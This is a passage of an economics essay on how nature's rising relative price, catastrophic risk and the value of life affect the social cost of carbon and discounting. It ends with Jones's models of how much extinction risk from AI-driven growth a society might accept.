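For their central calibration, Drupp and Hänsel chose less extreme values. They took δ (1.1 percent) and η (1.35) from a survey of experts on discounting. They set non-market damage at 1.65 percent of output for 3°C of warming, which is about half of all damage, in line with the average answer of 213 experts in another survey. Their σ of 0.9 lies between the average of about 0.7 implied by earlier modellers' assumptions and the 1.3 that Drupp and Hänsel derived from 40 valuation studies of environmental, health and cultural goods.

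With these values, p falls from 4.1 percent in 2020 to 1.9 percent in 2100, and the social cost of carbon rises from $87 a ton to $624. Warming peaks at 3.1°C, rather than the 3.7°C it would reach with perfect substitutes and everything else unchanged. The price effect lowers peak warming as much as cutting δ by 0.6 percentage points would.

Drupp and Hänsel write that neglecting relative prices would lead to an "underestimation" of the social cost of carbon by 56 percent in 2020 and 81 percent in 2100. These percentages make sense only as increases over the figure without the price effect, and the abstract gives an increase of more than 50 percent. If neglecting relative prices cut the 2100 figure by 81 percent, it would fall from $624 to $119, but the model gives $342 for that year even when warming does no non-market harm. The social cost of carbon without the price effect is therefore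 about $56 in 2020 and $345 in 2100.

This increase is relative to a case with perfect substitutes, although Wang and colleagues describe it as an increase over Nordhaus's own figure. Drupp and Hänsel's σ of 0.9 is close to the value implicit in standard DICE, so the price effect makes little difference relative to Nordhaus's model.

The value of σ is also open to question, since it is an average of modellers' assumptions and data. If σ is 1.3, as in the 40 studies, the social cost of carbon is $70 in 2020 and $442 in 2100. Both figures are 25 to 30 percent higher than with perfect substitutes.

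The p of 4.1 percent for 2020 is much higher than the 1.7 percent that Drupp and colleagues later derived from surveys and past growth. Much of the difference arises because consumption grows quickly in the model. With a σ of 0.9, a p of 4.1 percent requires consumption to outgrow nature by about 3.7 percentage points a year, while actual income per person grew by 1.8 percent a year between 1993 and 2016. The model also understates the loss of nature, which partly offsets the effect of high growth. In the model, nature declines only because of warming, which the optimal policy limits, but in reality changes in land use also reduce it.

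### Larger damages and rising prices multiply each other

Drupp and Hänsel also varied one input at a time across the range they considered plausible. The table shows the social cost of carbon, in dollars per ton, at the two ends of each range.

| Input | Range | 2020 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 117 to 70 | 1,035 to 442 |
| Non-market damage at 3°C (percent of output) | 0 to 9.5 | 49 to 263 | 342 to 1,836 |
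| δ (percent) | 0 to 6 | 245 to 11 | 1,330 to 70 |
| η | 0.1 to 3 | 521 to 21 | 1,361 to 203 |
| Subsistence requirement (percent of today's nature) | 0 to 20 | 87 to 87 | 621 to 627 |

The amount of non-market damage matters more than σ here, partly because its range is so wide. But most of its influence comes through relative prices. Drupp and Hänsel calculate that the price effect accounts for 89 percent of the increase in the social cost of carbon from $49 to $263 in 2020, and for 99.8 percent of the increase from $342 to $1,836 in 2100. With perfect substitutes, even very large damage to nature would add almost nothing to the 2100 figure, because people would by then be rich enough to make up for it with other goods. A high estimate therefore can't be divided neatly into a part due to damage and a part due to prices, since rising prices matter only if there is damage to value, and damage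 to nature in the distant future adds little to the estimate unless nature's relative price rises.

The subsistence requirement has almost no effect because the optimal policy keeps nature well above it, so the result is weak evidence about a world that fails to cut emissions.

GreenDICE, a 2021 extension of the 2013 version of DICE, treats nature as a stock, like machinery or buildings. A loss of nature therefore carries over into later years, whereas in the earlier models nature recovers as soon as the temperature falls. The optimal carbon tax for 2020 is $28 a ton in standard DICE. It rises to $72 when nature is an input to market goods, to $133 when nature also provides ecosystem services such as recreation, and to $160 when people also value the mere existence of species. With all three benefits included, emissions reach zero by 2050 and warming is 1.5°C in 2100.

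A third of the total increase, $44, comes from the first step, in which people still consume only market goods and the relative price of environmental goods plays no part. The other $88 comes from both newly counted benefits from nature and limited substitution, and the published runs do not separate the two. Rising relative prices seem to be the smaller part, because the assumed values of σ (about 1 to 7 for ecosystem services and 1.4 to 4.5 for existence values) make them rise fairly slowly. When the developers varied all the new inputs at random in 1,000 runs, the harm that warming does to the stock of nature had by far the most influence on the tax.

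### If tastes change

All these models except Wang and colleagues' assume that people in 2100 will care about nature as much as people do now, relative to other goods. In the utility function, the weight γ is constant. If it changes at a yearly rate g_γ, the relative price effect becomes:

p = g_γ/(1 − γ) + (g_C − g_E)/σ

Wang and colleagues examined the possibility that climate policy makes people value nature more, for example through environmental education paid for by a carbon tax. They let γ rise from 0.10 without any emission cuts to 0.12 when emissions reach zero. With σ at 0.5, this raises the social cost of carbon from $124 to $139 in 2020 (12 percent) and from $1,981 to $2,331 in 2100 (18 percent). They had no data on how strongly policy affects tastes and describe their value as a guess. If they instead assume that climate policy makes people resent conservation, the figure for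 2100 falls to $1,806, still almost five times that of standard DICE.

If policy can change tastes, a government that only maximizes utility has a reason to make people care less about nature, because ordinary goods are easier to supply. Wang and colleagues avoided this ethical problem by solving the model with fixed tastes, updating γ to match the resulting policy, and repeating both steps until the answer stopped changing.

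A more serious objection is that people who grow up with little nature may not miss it. By the formula, if scarcity alone gives a p of 1.9 percent, γ would have to fall from 10 percent to less than 2 percent within a century for changing tastes to cancel the price effect. A smaller shift would only weaken the effect. Even if tastes did cancel it, it would still be unclear whether a loss matters less because people have stopped noticing it.

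### Estimates from 2026

Recent work has focused on adding kinds of harm that earlier models left out. Bastien-Olvera, Aburto-Oropeza and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for ocean impacts nearly doubles the social cost of carbon*, added damage to corals, mangroves, fisheries, fish farming and seaports to a climate-economy model. This raises the social cost of carbon for 2020 by $48 a ton, with a middle range of $38 to $70, or by $168 a ton at a discount rate of 2 percent.

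According to *The hidden ocean cost of carbon*, a summary from CMCC, the institute of three of the researchers, nearly half of the ocean damage is harm to health, as people who depend on fish lose protein and micronutrients. The $48 is the difference between the model's estimates with and without ocean damage. It covers all the newly counted harm, including any rise in the value of that harm over time, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the price effect.

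The same caution applies to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists mostly at the Environmental Protection Agency. It estimates the harm to Americans from lost GDP alone at between $10 and $65 for a ton emitted in 2030, excluding a model in which warming slows growth permanently. Adding deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke raises the range to between $46 and $99.

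That increase of about $35 comes from counting deaths that GDP leaves out. Relative prices affect the estimate through the money value placed on each death, which depends on income. Where warming does more damage to GDP, people are poorer and the same deaths are assigned a lower value, though Kopits and colleagues find that this feedback is small. They also warn that anyone who combines GDP losses with non-market harm has to account for changes in income and relative scarcity when valuing and discounting that harm.

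## Where the argument carries over to catastrophic risks

Economists mainly use relative prices to value gradual losses, but several of those who developed the approach also apply it to catastrophes. Hoel and Sterner suggest that R could be negative if climate change is catastrophic. They prove that if nature declines so fast that total well-being falls in the long run, R ends up below δ, and below zero if δ is small enough.

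Whether well-being falls depends on σ. If σ is below 1, any lasting decline of nature eventually outweighs the growth of ordinary consumption. If σ is exactly 1, well-being falls only if nature shrinks by more than 22.5 percent a year, assuming that nature has a 10 percent share and consumption grows by 2.5 percent a year. If σ is above 1, well-being rises in the long run whatever happens to nature.

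Survey estimates of σ are about 1.7. With that value and a 10 percent share, Hoel and Sterner's utility function implies that 29 percent more ordinary consumption would make up for losing all of nature. Consumption growing at 2 percent a year would rise that much in 13 years. Since nature includes breathable air, the function clearly fails for losses this large, even if it fits small ones well.

The subsistence requirement avoids this absurdity, and Drupp suggests using it to define catastrophic climate change as the loss of the ecosystem services that subsistence requires. This loss can happen while much of nature still exists. But p has no upper limit near the requirement, so a price is little help there, and an analyst needs to know how likely these services are to fall below the requirement. Drupp wants climate policy to secure subsistence services before anything else.

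Nobody knows how close that threshold is. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) combined earlier research on eight tipping points, where part of the climate system could shift into a different state. They describe considerable uncertainty about the size and probability of these shifts, and even more about their economic effects.

### Fat tails and additive damage

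Sterner and Persson agree with the economist Martin Weitzman that the small chance of disaster is the best reason to cut emissions. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can easily matter more than the discount rate. His argument rests on "fat tails", meaning that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

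If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its level, an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable. If each further tenfold fall is more than a hundredth as likely as the one before, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Nordhaus summarizes it as requiring both fat tails and strong risk aversion. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked it against estimates of the social cost of carbon from three climate-economy models. The estimates from two models did not support it, and those from the third did so mainly at low discount rates. Previously published estimates gave it qualified support.

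The fat-tails argument is separate from the one about relative prices, because it concerns how bad the future might be, while the relative-price effect, p, concerns how values change along a given path. Sterner and Persson connect the two by assuming that a climate catastrophe would mainly damage vital ecosystem services and leave growth in manufacturing intact. In that case, nature becomes scarcer relative to other goods, and p is high. If a disaster instead ruined factories but spared forests, ordinary goods would become relatively scarce and p would be negative.

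Another of Weitzman's proposals is closer to the relative price effect. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) argues that, for extreme warming, subtracting the damage directly from utility may make as much sense as subtracting a percentage of output, which is what DICE does. The same warming then causes the same loss of well-being however rich people are. Because each dollar does less good for richer people, the money needed to make up for that loss rises at the rate ηg.

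With δ = 1 percent, η = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the discount rate r is 4 percent. In the DICE form, where the cost rises in line with income, p is 2 percent, which leaves an R of 2 percent. In the additive form, p is 3 percent and R is 1 percent, the same as δ. If a given amount of warming has the same cost today in both forms, the present value of the cost of that much warming a century from now is 2.7 times as high in the additive form as in the DICE form.

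### What a future life is worth

Preventing deaths is the closest parallel to protecting nature. Economic growth produces more goods per person, but each person still has one life, and people pay more to protect it as they get richer.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to measure how much people value a lower risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) takes $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. That is about six times average annual consumption, which is about $40,000.

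In theory, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in ordinary goods, where u(c) is the well-being that a year at consumption c provides and u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. If this value grows at the rate p, future life-years have an effective discount rate of R = r − p. With an income elasticity of ξ, p is ξg, and therefore:

R = δ + (η − ξ)g

Estimates of ξ for the risk of death vary widely. The 11 studies that Drupp and Hänsel collected have a mean of 1.21 and range from 0.47 to 3.30. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, published in 2016) cites a meta-analysis by Viscusi and Aldy that found a value below 1, and two studies that found that the value of life rose about twice as fast as income over time. Those two studies are more relevant to p, which measures change over time, but there are only two of them.

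The theory itself gives a further estimate. Jones uses this utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

The constant ū makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. If η is above 1, ū is also the most well-being that any amount of consumption can provide. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 6 today. As consumption grows, u rises at the rate g/v and u′ falls at the rate ηg, so their ratio grows at the sum of the two:

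p = ηg + g/v

Subtracting this from r = δ + ηg leaves:

R = δ − g/v

The term ηg cancels out. It is part of r because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people, but for the same reason a year of life is worth more dollars to them. R therefore equals pure time preference, δ, minus a small correction because life gets better as people get richer. If utility has an upper limit, life cannot keep getting better at a steady rate, so the correction shrinks toward zero and R approaches δ.

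The table applies these results with δ = 1 percent, η = 1.5 and g = 2 percent. The last column shows how many deaths today would count as much as 100 deaths a century from now.

| Growth in the value of life | p (percent) | R (percent) | Equivalent deaths today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| ξ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| ξ = 1.21 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 21 |
| Jones's utility function | 3.3, falling to 3.0 | 0.7, rising to 1.0 | 45 |
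| ξ = 2 | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |

The rows for 0.6 and 1.21 combine a ξ from one kind of evidence with an η from another. In Jones's utility function, ξ equals η + 1/v, so a ξ below η would mean that life is worse than death. If ξ is 1.21 and v is 6, η must be about 1.04, which lowers r to 3.1 percent and makes R 0.7 percent again. The higher figures for R are defensible only if η expresses a moral judgement about inequality between generations rather than how people themselves value money. Many economists treat η that way.

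### How much risk a richer society should accept

Jones uses the rising value of life to ask when growth stops being worth its dangers. In the simplest model in *Life and Growth*, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by some percentage, but with a small probability it kills everyone in that generation. Research is worth doing if the percentage gain in consumption exceeds the odds of disaster multiplied by v, the value of life relative to consumption.

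With v at 6, a 2 percent gain in consumption justifies accepting a risk of disaster of up to 1 in 300. After a century of 2 percent growth with η = 1.5, v is almost 20, and the same gain justifies a risk of only about 1 in 1,000. Eventually people become so rich that they choose to stop research altogether.

That last result depends on assuming that research can only endanger lives. When Jones lets scientists work on saving lives as well, consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could, because research shifts towards safety. This happens if η is above roughly 1.3. The share of American research spending devoted to health did rise, from about 7 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2007, although Jones notes other possible explanations.

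*The A.I. Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In one version, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, in percent. An η of 1.01 approximates logarithmic utility, and "infinite consumption" means that AI makes people infinitely rich at once.

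| η | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 93 | 57 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 27 |

When η is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people are already fairly close to the highest well-being that consumption can provide. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the gain and the possible loss are then both years of life. Jones presents these models to show what the decision whether to stop AI depends on, not to settle it.

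### Whether extinction fits the theory

The relative price effect describes how the value of one more unit of a good changes over time. Extinction is a far larger change, and it leaves no later consumption to measure the loss against.

But the people who decide whether to reduce the risk are alive, and they give up today's goods to reduce it. An analyst can add up the well-being that extinction would destroy, multiply it by the change in probability, and convert the result into money using today's marginal utility of consumption, u′. This calculation requires no prices from a world without people. Jones's AI model likewise compares total well-being with and without the technology.

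If the population is constant, v is 6 today and the other values are the same as before, all future well-being is worth about 700 years of today's consumption. Reducing the risk of extinction this year by 1 in 10,000 is therefore worth 7 percent of a year's consumption. An analyst who kept the value of a life-year at today's level and discounted it at 4 percent would get only 1.5 percent.

A weakness of this calculation is that v comes from small risks to individuals. Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. If it is, society should accept less risk than the models suggest.

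The calculation also counts people who have not been born. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when someone who would have had a good life never exists. Those who think it is no loss can count only people alive now. If 1 percent of them die each year from other causes, the 700 years fall to about 330, so preventing extinction is still worth a great deal. The disagreement matters far more when δ is low. At 0.1 percent, the total is about 7,800 years if future people count and 630 if they do not.

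In Jones's results, with very little discounting, an AI that brought infinite consumption and halved the death rate would be worth a 91 percent risk of extinction, even with η at 3. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows faster when people live longer. But even with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. These figures assume that an extra year for someone who would have lived anyway is worth as much as a year for someone who would otherwise never exist.

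Another difficulty is that the chance of extinction is itself a reason to discount. Stern's δ of 0.1 percent a year is based entirely on this chance, which amounts to almost 10 percent over a century. Discounting for it seems to imply, paradoxically, that the more likely extinction is, the less it is worth preventing.

Avoiding one danger is worth less if another is likely to end humanity soon. But the chance of extinction lowers the expected value of future money and future lives equally, so it changes r and R by the same amount and leaves p unchanged. If a policy permanently changes the risk, δ has to change with it. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity's expected future is 1,000 years, and halving the risk extends it to 2,000. An analyst who kept δ at 0.1 percent would miss the policy's main benefit.

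Finally, growth may not last. As with nature, p disappears without growth, but so does most of r. Sterner and Persson describe earlier work by Azar and Sterner, who assumed that incomes would level off once people were ten times as rich. At 2 percent growth, that would take about 116 years, and from then on r and R would both be 1 percent, whatever the value of ξ.
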